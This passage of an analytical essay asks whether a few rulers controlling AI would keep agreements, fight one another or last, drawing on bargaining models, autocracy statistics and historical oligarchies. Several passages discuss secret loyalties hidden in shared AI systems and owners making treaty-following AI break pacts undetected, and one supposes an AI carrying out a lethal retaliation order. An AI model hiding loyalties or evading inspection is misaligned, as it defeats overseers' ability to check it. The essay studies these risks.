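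Rulers inside one regime would find some parts of making and enforcing an agreement easier than states do. They are few, they could live and work near one another, and they could station inspectors in one another's data centres without giving secrets to a foreign power. A ruler who broke the agreement also couldn't retreat behind a border.

Killing one person is easier than destroying a state. A country's armed forces can still retaliate under a new president if the old one is killed, but if an oligarch's machines obey only him, a rival could win the war by assassinating him. He could instruct his AI to retaliate if he died by violence, and an obedient AI would carry out the threat even though he could no longer benefit. But the AI would have to distinguish murder from a heart attack, and a mistake could destroy the regime. His colleagues might also see him as more dangerous every year as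 he aged and his natural death became more likely.

Secrets might also be easier to keep. A government's secret project needs many scientists and officials, some of whom may talk. An oligarch whose AI did the research could keep a project almost entirely to himself, so his fellow oligarchs might get less warning than states usually get of each other's projects.

### How big a lead is dangerous

Bargains are easier to enforce when no ruler can defeat the others. Comparing rival AI models on standard tests isn't enough to tell whether this is the case, because the tests only measure how well a model does certain tasks. A ruler's power to coerce also depends on how many copies of the model he can run, how many robots and weapons it controls, which networks it can enter and how well his rivals defend theirs. A ruler with a slightly worse model and ten times as many chips might easily be the stronger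 one. The best models might also be secret, in which case public test results would leave them out.

Even an exact measure of each side's power would not say who would win. In Myerson's model, a side with strength a beats a side with strength b with probability

aˢ/(aˢ + bˢ),

where s measures how decisive superior strength is. Myerson concentrates on values of s between 1 and 2. The table shows how often a ruler who is 20% stronger than his rival would win.

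| s | Chance that the stronger ruler wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 1.5 | 57% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 86% |

If s is small, rulers can tolerate fairly large differences in power, and a secret improvement must be big to tempt anyone to use it. If s is 10, even a small secret improvement could make starting a war worthwhile. Herd expects AI to invent weapons that can win a war in a single strike, which would mean s is very high.

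### What would settle the question

Much of this disagreement depends on whether rivals could detect a secret bid for power in time to stop it. Researchers could test part of this now. One team would try to hide a large AI project, or a secret loyalty in a shared AI system, and another team with comparable AI would try to find it with the access a suspicious co-ruler might realistically get. The researchers would record how long detection took and how often the searchers accused a team that had hidden nothing.

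They could test treaty-following AI in a similar way. The owner would get several months and full access to the system, and would try to make it break the pact without the inspectors noticing. If owners usually succeeded, such AI would add little to an ordinary promise.

Researchers would need to repeat these tests as AI improved. If both teams got better AI and the searchers found hidden projects sooner, mutual inspection would look more promising. If the hiders gained more, a pact that was safe when signed would become more dangerous over time. The tests would be better at showing that an inspection system fails than that it works, since a ruler with the world at stake would try harder to hide a project than a research team would.

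Stronger evidence would come from real rivals who accepted inspections and kept their agreement even after one of them gained a clear chance to win by cheating. If they kept it only while none of them could win, their compliance would be weak evidence of what a ruler would do when cheating could bring him victory.

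## Whether rulers with plenty would still have reason to fight

Inspections and pacts matter only if one ruler would otherwise attack another. A ruler who has everything he wants has no use for his rival's half of the world, so two such rulers might live in peace even if neither could trust the other's promises.

### Norway and the appeal of a coup

One commenter on Rose Hadshar's post *Sense making about extreme power concentration* disagreed with others who expected AI to end democracy. The commenter accepted that democracy grew up where states needed workers and soldiers, but argued that a coup becomes a less attractive bet if there is enough to make everyone fairly rich. The commenter's example was Norway, which made a lot of money from oil without becoming much more authoritarian. Even if natural resources came to provide 95% of Norway's income, the commenter expected it to stay a democracy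 and share the money widely. The commenter also expected that Norway's poorest tenth would then live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country does today.

Another commenter gave the reply mentioned earlier, that factions fight because they fear for their survival, and added that AI would make it easier to remove a rival faction. The commenter also expected people no longer limited by wealth to quarrel more about identity, and said such quarrels easily come to seem like matters of survival. The commenter gave no examples because they seemed too political for the forum, and deleted a passage that called Congo and Nigeria more typical than Norway.

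The first commenter answered that Norway, unlike the other two countries, was already a rich democracy when it found oil. Norway has stayed democratic, but it was the only such case the commenter knew of, and oil has never provided close to 95% of its income.

Norway, a democracy, is the wrong comparison for a group that has already subdued everyone else. Windfalls from natural resources have generally left democracies as they were and made autocracies more autocratic. Oil wealth has also not reliably kept autocrats from fighting one another. The Saudi royal family has held power for generations, but in Nigeria military officers repeatedly overthrew one another.

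The insiders who removed most of the dictators in Svolik's count are a closer comparison, since many of them already lived in luxury. Their behaviour suggests that comfort alone doesn't stop people from plotting. But a rich general could still become much richer by replacing the dictator, who often had the power to dismiss or kill him. A ruler who already owned half the world would risk more than that general did, for a smaller gain.

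### The odds a very rich ruler would need

Suppose two rulers each have a billion times what a person needs to survive. If subsistence costs $2 a day, each has an income of about $730 billion a year. A ruler who attacks and wins doubles his wealth, and one who loses falls to subsistence.

If every dollar is worth as much to him as the last, as in the earlier two-ruler model, and fighting costs nothing, he gains by attacking whenever his chance of winning is above 50%. But suppose he values wealth logarithmically, which means that every doubling is worth the same to him. It takes about 29.9 doublings to get from subsistence to a billion times subsistence. Victory would add one more, and defeat would take away all 29.9. If p is his chance of winning, an attack pays only when

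p × 1 > (1 − p) × 29.9,

which means that p must be above about 97%.

In surveys, life satisfaction often rises roughly with the logarithm of income, but nobody has surveyed people as rich as these rulers would be. If a ruler's wants were completely satisfied, he would gain nothing by winning, so even certain victory would not give him a reason to fight.

Plenty also lets a winner spare the loser while giving up little, though the prospect of mercy makes attacking less risky. A winner might let the loser keep a tenth of his fortune, which would still be a hundred million times subsistence. An attacker who could count on the same treatment if he lost would need only about a 78% chance of winning to make the attack worthwhile.

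### What fear does to those odds

Now suppose that if the ruler holds back, there is a 30% chance that his rival will strike first and win. Holding back gives him only a 70% chance of keeping his 29.9 doublings, while attacking gives him a chance p of having 30.9. He attacks when

p > 0.7 × 29.9/30.9,

or about 68%. Fear has undone most of what plenty achieved.

The table shows the chance of winning he would need at different levels of danger.

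| Chance that the rival strikes first and wins | Needed if every dollar counts equally | Needed if every doubling counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 45% | 87% |
| 30% | 35% | 68% |
| 50% | 25% | 48% |

Making defeat worse would do little to deter a frightened ruler, because he also risks defeat by waiting. If waiting carries a 30% chance of losing everything, he is safer attacking once his attack has a less than 30% chance of failing, and he would do so even if he didn't want his rival's property.

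A small yearly danger can have the same effect on a ruler who expects to live a long time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the rival attacks and wins, and that a successful attack on the rival would end the danger for good. A ruler who expects to live another twenty years should attack if his chance of winning is above 88%, while one who expects to live another hundred should attack if it is above 61%. AI that made rulers both rich and long-lived might therefore make them more willing to attack one another than riches alone would.

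A rival who also has plenty shouldn't attack out of greed, but he might attack because he fears being attacked first. Suppose a ruler who strikes first wins 80% of the time, and each has an even chance if both strike at once. If the rulers value every extra dollar equally, each does better to attack, whatever he expects the other to do. If they value every doubling of their wealth equally, each does better to hold back unless he sees more than about a 36% chance of his rival attacking. So plenty can make peace possible between rulers who would otherwise be certain to fight, but only if each believes the other is content.

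Rulers with plenty may find it hard to keep believing that their rivals are satisfied. Each ruler knows that his rival fought his way to the top and may have had more than enough before he started. He can't see what his rival wants, and a rival who wanted everything would also claim to be satisfied.

It is also unclear whether competing rulers can have plenty. Cousin_it, a LessWrong contributor, argues that competition can use up any amount of resources, and that anyone who refuses to spend them gets taken over. In Myerson's formula for who wins a fight, only the ratio between the two sides' strength matters, so if both rulers acquire a thousand times as many machines, neither is any safer. Seth Herd replied that nobody can keep spending everything on weapons forever without using them, and he expected the period of intense competition to be short.

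The best evidence that fear makes leaders fight comes from foreign wars. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans use more than eighty years of conflicts to argue that leaders who expect a coup or revolution have much less to lose by starting a war than leaders who expect to leave office peacefully. This supports the view that insecurity makes leaders take risks, although attacking another country is different from attacking a fellow ruler at home.

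Beria's fall is closer to the case of an oligarchy, because his colleagues moved against him out of fear even though he had tried to win them over with comforts. But it is only one case, and after killing him they had good reason to say they had acted in self-defence.

### Rank and revenge

Some things stay scarce however rich people become. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), because their value to a person depends on how that person compares with others. AI could give two rulers a thousand palaces each, but only one of them could be the most powerful person in the world.

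Sara Solnick and David Hemenway found in *Is More Always Better?* (1998) that many people would give up a lot to rank above others. They asked students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would be poorer but ahead. The choice was hypothetical, however, and few of them would have risked their lives to overtake their neighbours. Those who rise to the top of an autocracy probably care about rank more than most people do, but the survey can't show how much more.

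Wars between states offer some evidence that rulers fight over rank. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow sorted the motives for wars since 1648 into fear, interest, standing and revenge. He concluded that standing was the most common motive and that a minority of the wars were fought for security or material gain. If he is right, abundance would remove a motive that has caused relatively few wars. But Lebow had to judge motives from historical records, and leaders often have several at once, as when a king conquers a province for both glory and taxes. His cases are also wars between states, whose leaders could usually hope to survive a defeat.

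Rivalry over rank doesn't have to end in violence. Two rulers could each be supreme in their own territory, or compete over who builds the finest city. These alternatives would satisfy someone who wants admiration, but not someone who can't bear to have an equal.

A ruler who wants revenge may not accept any payment. The purges that left a few people in charge would probably also leave some of them with dead friends and relatives to avenge. Abundance would do little to weaken their desire for revenge directly, though it would give them more to lose. Herd doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries. If Herd is right, revenge would be most dangerous soon after a ruling group formed, when its members also knew least about whether they could trust one another. The main evidence is again the wars Lebow studied, but most of the revenge he describes was for lost territory rather than dead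 relatives.

### Ideology and plans for the far future

Rulers may also fight over what to do with the world. Abundance can make winning this fight matter more, because AI would let the winner carry out projects that earlier rulers could only imagine.

Commenters on *Sense making about extreme power concentration* disagree about how much ideology influences people independently of their material interests. One argues that ideology mostly follows those interests, and says that European Christians were fairly opposed to slavery, at least of other Christians, until New World colonies made unpaid labour extremely profitable, when they decided they had a duty to enslave and convert Africans. If ideology always worked this way, rulers with nothing to gain from each other's property would soon become more tolerant. But the example shows people adopting a belief when it became convenient, which is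 weak evidence that they drop beliefs that stop being convenient.

Unselfish aims can be harder to satisfy than selfish ones. A person can enjoy only so many houses, but someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist can always use another planet. Suppose the ruler with a billion times subsistence also has a cause that does good in proportion to the resources he spends on it. If devoting all the world's resources to the cause would be worth as much to him as his 29.9 doublings of personal wealth, the chance of winning he needs to make fighting worthwhile falls from 97% to about 74%, even if he doesn't fear his rival.

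Concern for the population could also lead a ruler to attack. In the same discussion, one commenter suggested that rulers with only a little goodwill would protect everyone else, since this would cost them a tiny part of their wealth. Another agreed, but thought well-meaning people would first have to use AI to take over the government, before the others killed or enslaved almost everyone. Herd similarly wrote in 2026 that good people may be reluctant to seize power, but he thinks they will get over their scruples if they learn from a reliable AGI that the alternative is much worse. If two rulers each believed that the other's rule would be much worse, both could attack and feel justified.

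Rulers with different plans for the far future have less reason to fight if both plans can be carried out. If one wants to fill space with cities and the other wants to fill it with gardens, they can divide the galaxies between them. A division wouldn't fully satisfy a ruler who wants the whole universe left empty, or who thinks the other's project is an atrocity wherever it happens. Even then, each might prefer getting half of what he wants to risking it for everything, if he could trust the other to keep to the division.

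There is little evidence about whether rulers with plenty would still fight. Past rulers fought over religion and how to organise society, but they also wanted land and feared invasion, so it is hard to tell how much they would have fought over doctrine alone. They are also a limited guide because none of them could expect to decide how people would live on other planets.

### Whether secure power makes rulers better

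A ruler's aims might change after he has won. Cousin_it and Herd debated this in 2026, privately revising their statements in response to each other for about ten rounds before publishing. Their debate was about how one or a few people controlling superintelligence would treat everyone else, but the answer also matters for how rulers would treat each other.

Cousin_it thinks that people abuse power more as they get more of it. He points to Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, and argues that the difference came from how much power Leopold had over each. He doesn't think rulers become kinder when they can do without people's labour, since the early United States had little need of Native Americans and treated them terribly. He also doesn't expect AI advisers to restrain a ruler, because the ruler would choose an AI that agreed with him and might drift towards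 seeing other people as less real.

Herd replies that rulers have behaved badly because they were afraid or greedy, or because their subordinates lied to them. A monarch who lost his throne might see his family tortured to death. Leopold wanted rubber, and settlers wanted the Native Americans' land. Herd's example of ignorance is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed. A ruler with superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, immensely rich and well informed. Herd believes most people wish others more good than harm, so he expects such a ruler to become better over the decades. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%.

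One objection to Herd's view is that physically safe people still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control his subjects' opinions. Herd accepts that rulers would still want approval, but thinks wanting it would be far less stressful than fearing torture, and that giving people what they want is an easy way to be liked. Another objection is that people often improve because life forces them to, and a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never feel the need to improve.

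The evidence on both sides is poor. The historical rulers Cousin_it cites had something to gain from the people they mistreated, so they don't show what a ruler would do without that incentive. His point that rich societies still allow easily preventable homelessness is stronger evidence, because it concerns people who could help without giving up much. Herd concedes that nobody has ever held secure absolute power, and that he has to predict its effects from psychology that supports his view only indirectly. One of his main historical examples is Russian serfdom, where he thinks landowners were cruel mostly for money. He says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models.

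Even if Herd is right about a sole ruler, his argument doesn't apply to an oligarchy whose members can still destroy one another, because they would be rich but not safe. Herd also thinks competition for power makes people worse. Cousin_it expects competition among a few rulers to favour those who care least about ordinary people, because helping them uses resources. The two disagree about what happens after one ruler has won, but neither expects the struggle itself to make rulers better people.

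Herd's argument gives a contented ruler another reason to fight. If he needs to feel safe before he can relax, getting richer won't be enough while his rival remains. Beating the rival might look like the only way to stop being afraid, and a well-meaning ruler could tell himself that he would be kinder afterwards.

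## How ruling groups have lasted and ended in history

Nobody has ruled through AI yet, so we can't check whether such rulers would be contented or frightened. But hundreds of autocrats have ruled through soldiers and officials, and researchers have recorded how long they lasted and who removed them from power.

### Dictators who survive their first years

Svolik's finding that insiders removed more than two-thirds of fallen dictators covers only those who lost power unconstitutionally. According to McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, about two-thirds of all the dictators in his data lost power that way. So insiders removed roughly 45% of all dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, which is less than half, though they were still the greatest danger a dictator faced.

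Most dictators don't hold power for long. The median in Svolik's data is three and a half years. The mean is 7.2 years, because a few men ruled for decades, and about one in ten lasted twenty years or more. McGovern also gives Svolik's figures for how the danger from insiders changes:

| Years in office when the leader lost power | Share who lost it in a coup |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 78% |
| 6–10 | 74% |
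| 11–15 | 52% |
| 25–30 | 12% |

The yearly risk of losing power by any means also falls with time in office. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* explains this pattern by dividing dictatorships into contested and established ones. In a contested dictatorship, the dictator's allies can still threaten a coup if he takes more than his share. In an established one, which amounts to personal rule, he has taken so much power that the threat is no longer credible. Machiavelli made much the same distinction between the King of France, who could not safely take away his barons' privileges, and the Turkish sultan, whose ministers were his slaves.

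Svolik's book opens with Bashar al-Assad's precarious first day as president of Syria, and Assad later fitted the pattern. His inner circle did not overthrow him during his 24 years in power. He fled advancing rebels in December 2024, after much of his army had stopped fighting for him.

McGovern has a good objection to Svolik's statistics. Svolik uses a leader's time in office as a stand-in for how much power the leader has taken from his allies, then uses it to explain how much longer the leader lasts, which is nearly circular. McGovern proposes measuring purges more directly, by counting how many cabinet members a dictator replaces each year, although a dictator doesn't always need a given minister's support.

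Dictators' risk of losing power would also appear to fall over time if each one's risk stayed the same, because those at greatest risk would tend to fall first. If half of a hundred new dictators faced a 30% risk of losing power each year and the other half faced 5%, 17 or 18 would fall in the first year. After ten years about 31 would be left, all but one or two of them from the safer half, and only about 6% of these survivors would fall in the following year. If this kind of sorting explains most of the pattern, surviving its first decade would not make a group of rulers with AI safer, though it would give outsiders good reason to think that the group had been fairly safe all along.

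### Juntas, parties and strongmen

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), counted regimes as well as leaders, and identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them. Military men governed Bolivia for most of the period from 1964 to 1979, but they count three regimes there: a populist army faction ruling with civilian allies, then the top commanders ruling together, and then a government under Colonel Hugo Banzer's personal control.

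Their figures roughly match the distinction between how long a ruler, a ruling group and autocratic control last. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before someone removed them, and regimes lasted about twice as long. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy was 23 years in one dataset and 28 in another. When a dictator fell, his regime survived him about half the time.

How long a regime lasts depends a good deal on its type. The table shows the two types for which Geddes and colleagues state both yearly rates in the text. The rates for leaders exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions.

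| | Chance per year that the leader loses power | Chance per year that the regime ends |
|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | 16–20% | about 13% |
| Monarchies | about 5% | about 2% |

Party regimes look more like monarchies. Their leaders change somewhat more often than kings do, but the party usually stays in power when a leader leaves. Geddes and colleagues find that party regimes and monarchies last about as long as the typical stretch of autocracy, which has a median length of 23 years in the dataset they use for this comparison. Military and personalist regimes last a median of only eight years.

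Military regimes are the closest in these data to an oligarchy of armed equals. Geddes and colleagues count a regime as military only if other officers can constrain the leader, and classify a general who rules alone as personalist. Their high failure rate therefore seems to strongly support the internal-conflict argument.

Juntas often end because the officers decide to give up power. Military regimes are the only major type of autocracy that ends more often through an election or a change of rules than through force. An officer who stops governing can return to his military career, and his colleagues keep their weapons. Rulers who had used AI to subdue everyone might have nothing comparable to return to. If so, their group would have one less reason to break up, but its members would also lack a safe way out of a quarrel.

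Much of the apparent conflict between the short life of personalist regimes and Svolik's claim that personal rule lasts comes from counting different rulers. A strongman who dominates policy and appointments for three years before a rival shoots him has led a personalist regime, but he was never an established dictator in Svolik's sense, because someone could still remove him. Together, the two findings suggest that winning a power struggle does not guarantee a long reign, but that the few rulers who go on to eliminate every threat from their allies tend to stay in power for a long time.

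Losing office is also much more dangerous for personalist dictators than for party leaders. Geddes and colleagues report that 69% of personalist dictators went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed by their successors after they fell, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes. A party leader who expects to survive his removal has less reason to fight to the end to keep power, or to strike at a colleague who may want his job.

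### Kings and their heirs

Monarchies offer a much longer record. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) traced what happened to 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared three ways of choosing the next king. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under agnatic seniority, which was common in Slavic countries, the crown passed to the king's next brother. In elective monarchies, the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family.

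| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share whom domestic enemies overthrew | Average reign (years) | Average age gap between monarch and successor (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 |

The count of overthrown kings includes those who died in civil wars as well as those whom rivals murdered or forced to abdicate.

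A clear succession rule was not enough to protect a king. Agnatic seniority, under which a king's brother inherits before his son, normally settled who came next, just as primogeniture did, but kings under it fared worst. Kokkonen and Sundell think the heir's age explains this. An heir has good reason to wait only if he expects to outlive the ruler by many years, and a king's son is more likely to do that than his brother. Kings succeeded by their brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne by force as kings succeeded by their sons. This also supports the worry that a ruler who never aged would be in danger from his heir.

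Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture, which would make the rule look more protective than it was. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state and found that a king's risk of being deposed was about 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. Fixed differences between states such as France and Poland can't explain that result. But dynasties may have changed the law just when they were growing stronger for other reasons, and only twelve states changed their rules at all.

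Other studies of the same period had similar findings. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) examines the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years. It finds that the risk of civil war rose substantially after these deaths, and that hereditary succession reduced this risk. Because a king's enemies do not choose when he falls fatally ill, the succession itself probably caused the increase. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarises a book on 27 monarchies, adds that both reigns and dynasties lasted longer under primogeniture.

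The evidence from these centuries is weaker for the claim that regular council meetings keep rulers safe than for the claim about heirs. Kings in states with a parliament faced about half the risk of kings in states without one, but the difference disappeared when Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state. Their measure records only whether a parliament met at least once in a century, which is too crude to show whether it restrained anybody.

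A drawback of primogeniture was that it sometimes put children and incompetents on the throne. States that practised it were more likely to lose their kings to foreign enemies in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, but less likely to do so later. Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout, ten were still independent at the end of the period and only one had been conquered by foreigners. None of the 11 states that always used one of the other rules survived, and nine of them fell to conquest. A group that ruled the whole world would face no foreign army that could exploit a weak ruler, so such a rule would be less risky for it than for a medieval kingdom.

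### Who holds the weapons

Kings and dictators are mostly single rulers, so statistics about them are little help in understanding what a handful of equals can do to one another, and it is more useful to look at particular groups. In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters sorts these groups partly by who controls the force that protects them. He defines oligarchs by the enormous fortunes they have to defend, not by the offices they hold. In a warring oligarchy, each oligarch has his own armed men. In a ruling oligarchy, they govern together and have handed much of their force to a common institution. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one man controls the weapons and protects the others' property as long as it suits him. In a civil oligarchy, the rich are unarmed and the law protects them.

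When Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, he left a half-brother unfit to rule and an unborn son. His generals proclaimed both kings and divided the provinces among themselves. Perdiccas, the regent, had only his own army to enforce the settlement, and his officers murdered him within about three years, while he was attacking his colleague Ptolemy in Egypt. The generals could take one another's land, treasure and even soldiers. Around 316 BC, the general Eumenes's veterans handed him over to his enemy Antigonus in exchange for their captured families and baggage.

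After Persia fell, no foreign power was strong enough to make Alexander's generals cooperate. They united out of fear of whoever among them was strongest. Several of them allied against Antigonus and killed him at the battle of Ipsus in 301 BC. The fighting went on for another twenty years, until the last of the generals was dead.

Three dynasties divided most of the empire, although Tullock would have expected one winner. The original group destroyed itself within about forty years, but one member, Ptolemy, and his descendants ruled Egypt as autocrats for nearly three centuries, until 30 BC. Distance probably did much to prevent any one ruler from taking the whole empire, since an army marching on Egypt had to cross a desert and then the Nile. Rulers who could attack one another's data centres from anywhere would lack that protection.

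Rome's Second Triumvirate ended with one man in power. Mark Antony, Lepidus and Octavian each commanded legions when they agreed to rule together in 43 BC. A law gave them extraordinary powers for five years, but only the three of them could enforce it. At first, they needed one another to fight the men who had murdered Julius Caesar. After winning that war, they still faced Sextus Pompey, who held Sicily and could cut off Rome's grain.

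Sextus lost in 36 BC, and the partnership began to break down almost at once. Lepidus tried to keep Sicily for himself, so Octavian went to his camp and persuaded his soldiers to change sides. He let Lepidus live, but without any power. Two rulers were left, and in 31 BC Octavian defeated Antony at Actium. Octavian then ruled for the rest of his life, as the emperor Augustus. The sequence is close to what Acemoglu's model predicts for a group of three that loses a member, although the model doesn't account for soldiers being persuaded to change sides.

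In 40 BC, Octavian and Antony came close to war at Brundisium, but many of their soldiers had served together under Caesar and did not want to fight one another. According to the ancient historian Appian, the soldiers pressed their commanders to come to terms, and the agreement kept the triumvirate together for several more years.

Venice's nobles, whom Winters places among the ruling oligarchies, lasted far longer. In 1297 they largely closed the Great Council to new families, and their descendants governed the city until Napoleon arrived in 1797. Nobles could compete for offices and profitable voyages, but none had an army that a rival could seize. The state built the war galleys in its own shipyard. On land it usually hired foreign captains and sent nobles to watch them.

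The Venetian nobles made it very hard for any one of them to capture their common forces. After a failed coup in 1310, they set up the Council of Ten to deal with conspiracies. Its members served one-year terms and could not serve two in a row. The nobles chose the doge, the head of state, through many rounds of voting and drawing lots, which made the result hard to buy. When Doge Marin Falier plotted to make himself a real prince in 1355, the Ten had him beheaded. War with Genoa, and later with the Ottoman Empire, gave the nobles a reason to keep the fleet strong and stay united behind it. There were also more than a thousand nobles, so it was hard to bribe or frighten enough of them.

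China's leaders had also placed their weapons under a common institution, but that didn't stop one of them, Xi Jinping, from taking charge. After Mao died in 1976, his successors wanted to prevent another Mao. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms, and the party developed retirement customs for its top leaders. As Svolik describes, the main party and government bodies began to meet regularly under formal rules. Xi became party leader in November 2012, the same year that Svolik's book gave China as an example of regular, institutionalised changes of leader.

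Xi used the party's anti-corruption inspectors against powerful officials, including Zhou Yongkang, who had run domestic security and sat on the party's highest committee. In 2018 the legislature removed the presidential term limit, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader. His colleagues could lose their posts, their freedom and their families' fortunes, but none had an army to defend himself with. The army answered to a party commission that Xi had chaired since the day he became leader. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, had waited two years for that post because Jiang Zemin would not give it up.

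Party elders had done much to enforce the earlier customs, and their influence faded as they aged and died. Later events fit Boix and Svolik's warning that institutions restrain a leader only while his allies can credibly threaten to rebel. The leaders also shared a fear that the party would collapse as the Soviet one had. That fear may have discouraged them from fighting openly, but it was also a good argument for a stronger leader.

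In these cases, rulers went to war with one another when they kept their own armies but not when they pooled their forces. Pooling protected the Chinese leaders from civil war but not from Xi, because one person could hold the top posts in the party, the army and the state for as long as he could keep them. Venice gave its key offices to different people and replaced them often. A group that shared a single AI army would therefore need to worry most about who could get control of it, and for how long. Four cases, chosen because they ended differently, can't show that control of the forces decided the outcome, and Venice also had its lagoon, its trade and a great deal of luck.

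Rulers also cannot count on an outside enemy to keep them together. Kokkonen and Sundell found that the more often foreigners had overthrown a state's kings, the more likely its own elite was to overthrow them too. A foreign threat does give rulers a reason to cooperate, and the triumvirs fell out once they had beaten Sextus. But it also gives disgruntled members of the elite a powerful ally, and the leader may lose the war.

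### From yearly risks to centuries

If a regime has the same hazard rate h every year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the rates for military regimes and monarchies and to two lower ones.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | about 1 in a million | practically none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
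| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |

To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs a risk of ending each year below about 0.07%. The risk for modern monarchies is nearly thirty times that. A European king under primogeniture had about a 0.7% chance of losing his throne to domestic enemies in each year of his reign. Even that is ten times too high, though a dynasty often survived the fall of one king.

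On these figures, an AI-backed oligarchy only as stable as the most durable kinds of past autocracy would very probably fall within a few centuries. That would support the internal-conflict argument's claim that ruling groups don't last, whether or not the rulers themselves caused the fall. It would not show that autocratic control ends, since another autocracy often replaces the one that falls.

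We can't learn much from the figures about whether a far lower rate is possible, and counting more cases since 1946 can't settle it. To be 95% confident that some kind of regime has an annual hazard rate below 0.07%, we would need about 4,300 years of observations of such regimes without a failure. Geddes and colleagues have 4,587 yearly observations of countries, so almost all of them would have to come from a kind of autocracy that never broke down.

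The Venetian oligarchy's five hundred years in power are some evidence that it was well designed, but weaker evidence than they seem. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year has about one chance in 150 of lasting that long. If history contained a few hundred such oligarchies, one or two would probably last as long as Venice did, and those are the ones people would remember and write about.

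The calculation also assumes that the rate never changes. Real rates rise around a succession and fall as the weaker regimes drop out, and sometimes one event raises them for many regimes together. Communist parties would have looked very secure to anyone measuring their stability in early 1989, but of the 16 communist countries in 1988, only five still had the old regime a few years later. Even a dataset of dozens of regimes may provide little evidence about the shock that would bring most of them down, because such a shock has happened once or not at all.

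Uncertainty about the rate matters even more over very long spans. Suppose we think it 90% likely that AI-backed regimes will have a hazard rate of 5% a year, and 10% likely that it will be only 0.01%. The chance that such a regime lasts a thousand years is then about 9%, because almost every regime with the higher rate fails and about nine in ten with the lower rate survive. Using the weighted average of the two rates, about 4.5%, would wrongly put the chance near zero. An estimate for a thousand years therefore depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks it is that AI can make the rate extremely low, and hardly at all on the historical average.

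### What changes when soldiers don't matter

All these rulers depended on people who could disobey. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Svolik's finding that the military took part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. If machines replaced the soldiers, many of those changes could not happen in the same way. The total would not necessarily fall by that many, though, because some of the officers were partners in government with troops of their own, and their closest equivalent would be a co-ruler who owned an AI army.

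Human soldiers have sometimes brought down their own commanders and sometimes kept them from fighting each other. Lepidus lost his share of the Roman world without a battle because his men deserted to Octavian, and Eumenes's own veterans betrayed him. A ruler whose machines could not desert would be safer from that kind of defeat, so a rival would have to plan to destroy or hack them. But the soldiers at Brundisium stopped a war that their commanders were ready to fight, and obedient machines would have fought it. The historical rates combine both effects, and nobody has separated them.

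Yearly rates may also be a poor guide, because they reflect how often juntas and monarchies faced crises, deaths and new weapons. If AI packed ten years' worth of such events into one, a regime with the monarchies' 2% yearly risk would face about an 18% risk each year. Once the upheaval was over, the yearly risk might fall well below any in the historical record.

The findings about heirs probably carry over to AI-backed rule better than those about coups, because they depend on what the heir stands to gain. A young successor would still do well to wait, and an impatient one would still be a threat. But an heir with the right password might be able to take power without anyone's help, whereas a medieval prince who wanted the throne early had to find nobles willing to fight for him.

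## Whether a split among rulers frees the ruled

Rulers who fall out have sometimes freed the people they ruled. Around 508 BC, two Athenian aristocrats, Cleisthenes and Isagoras, were competing for power. According to Herodotus, Cleisthenes was losing, so he brought the common people into his faction. Isagoras called in Spartan troops, but a crowd besieged them on the Acropolis until they agreed to leave. Cleisthenes then reorganised the government to give ordinary male citizens much more power, and Athens became a democracy.

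The last step of the internal-conflict argument depends on something like this happening under AI-backed rule, but an oligarch in Cleisthenes's position might gain nothing by turning to the people.

### What usually follows a split

Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter made splits among rulers central to research on how dictatorships end. In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), they argued that transitions begin with divisions inside the regime, mainly between hard-liners and soft-liners who are more willing to open it up. Schmitter later recalled in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that they had almost no earlier research to draw on and relied mostly on case studies by other members of their project.

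In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote that a regime starts to crack when some of its members "go outside for support". As in Tullock's theory of coups, each member's safest choice depends on what the others do, so a leader's approaching death, an economic crisis or even a rumour can start a rush. Once some rulers appeal to outsiders, many more people may join in than they meant to invite. But Przeworski warned that the winners may then purge their weaker allies and set up a new autocracy.

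Most splits among rulers could end in something other than democracy, even if every transition to democracy begins with one. Geddes and colleagues tallied what happened after leaders and regimes fell between 1946 and 2010.

| Event | How often democracy followed |
|---|---|
| A leader lost power | Less than a quarter of the time |
| A regime broke down | Less than half the time |
| A regime broke down without force | Nearly three-quarters of the time |
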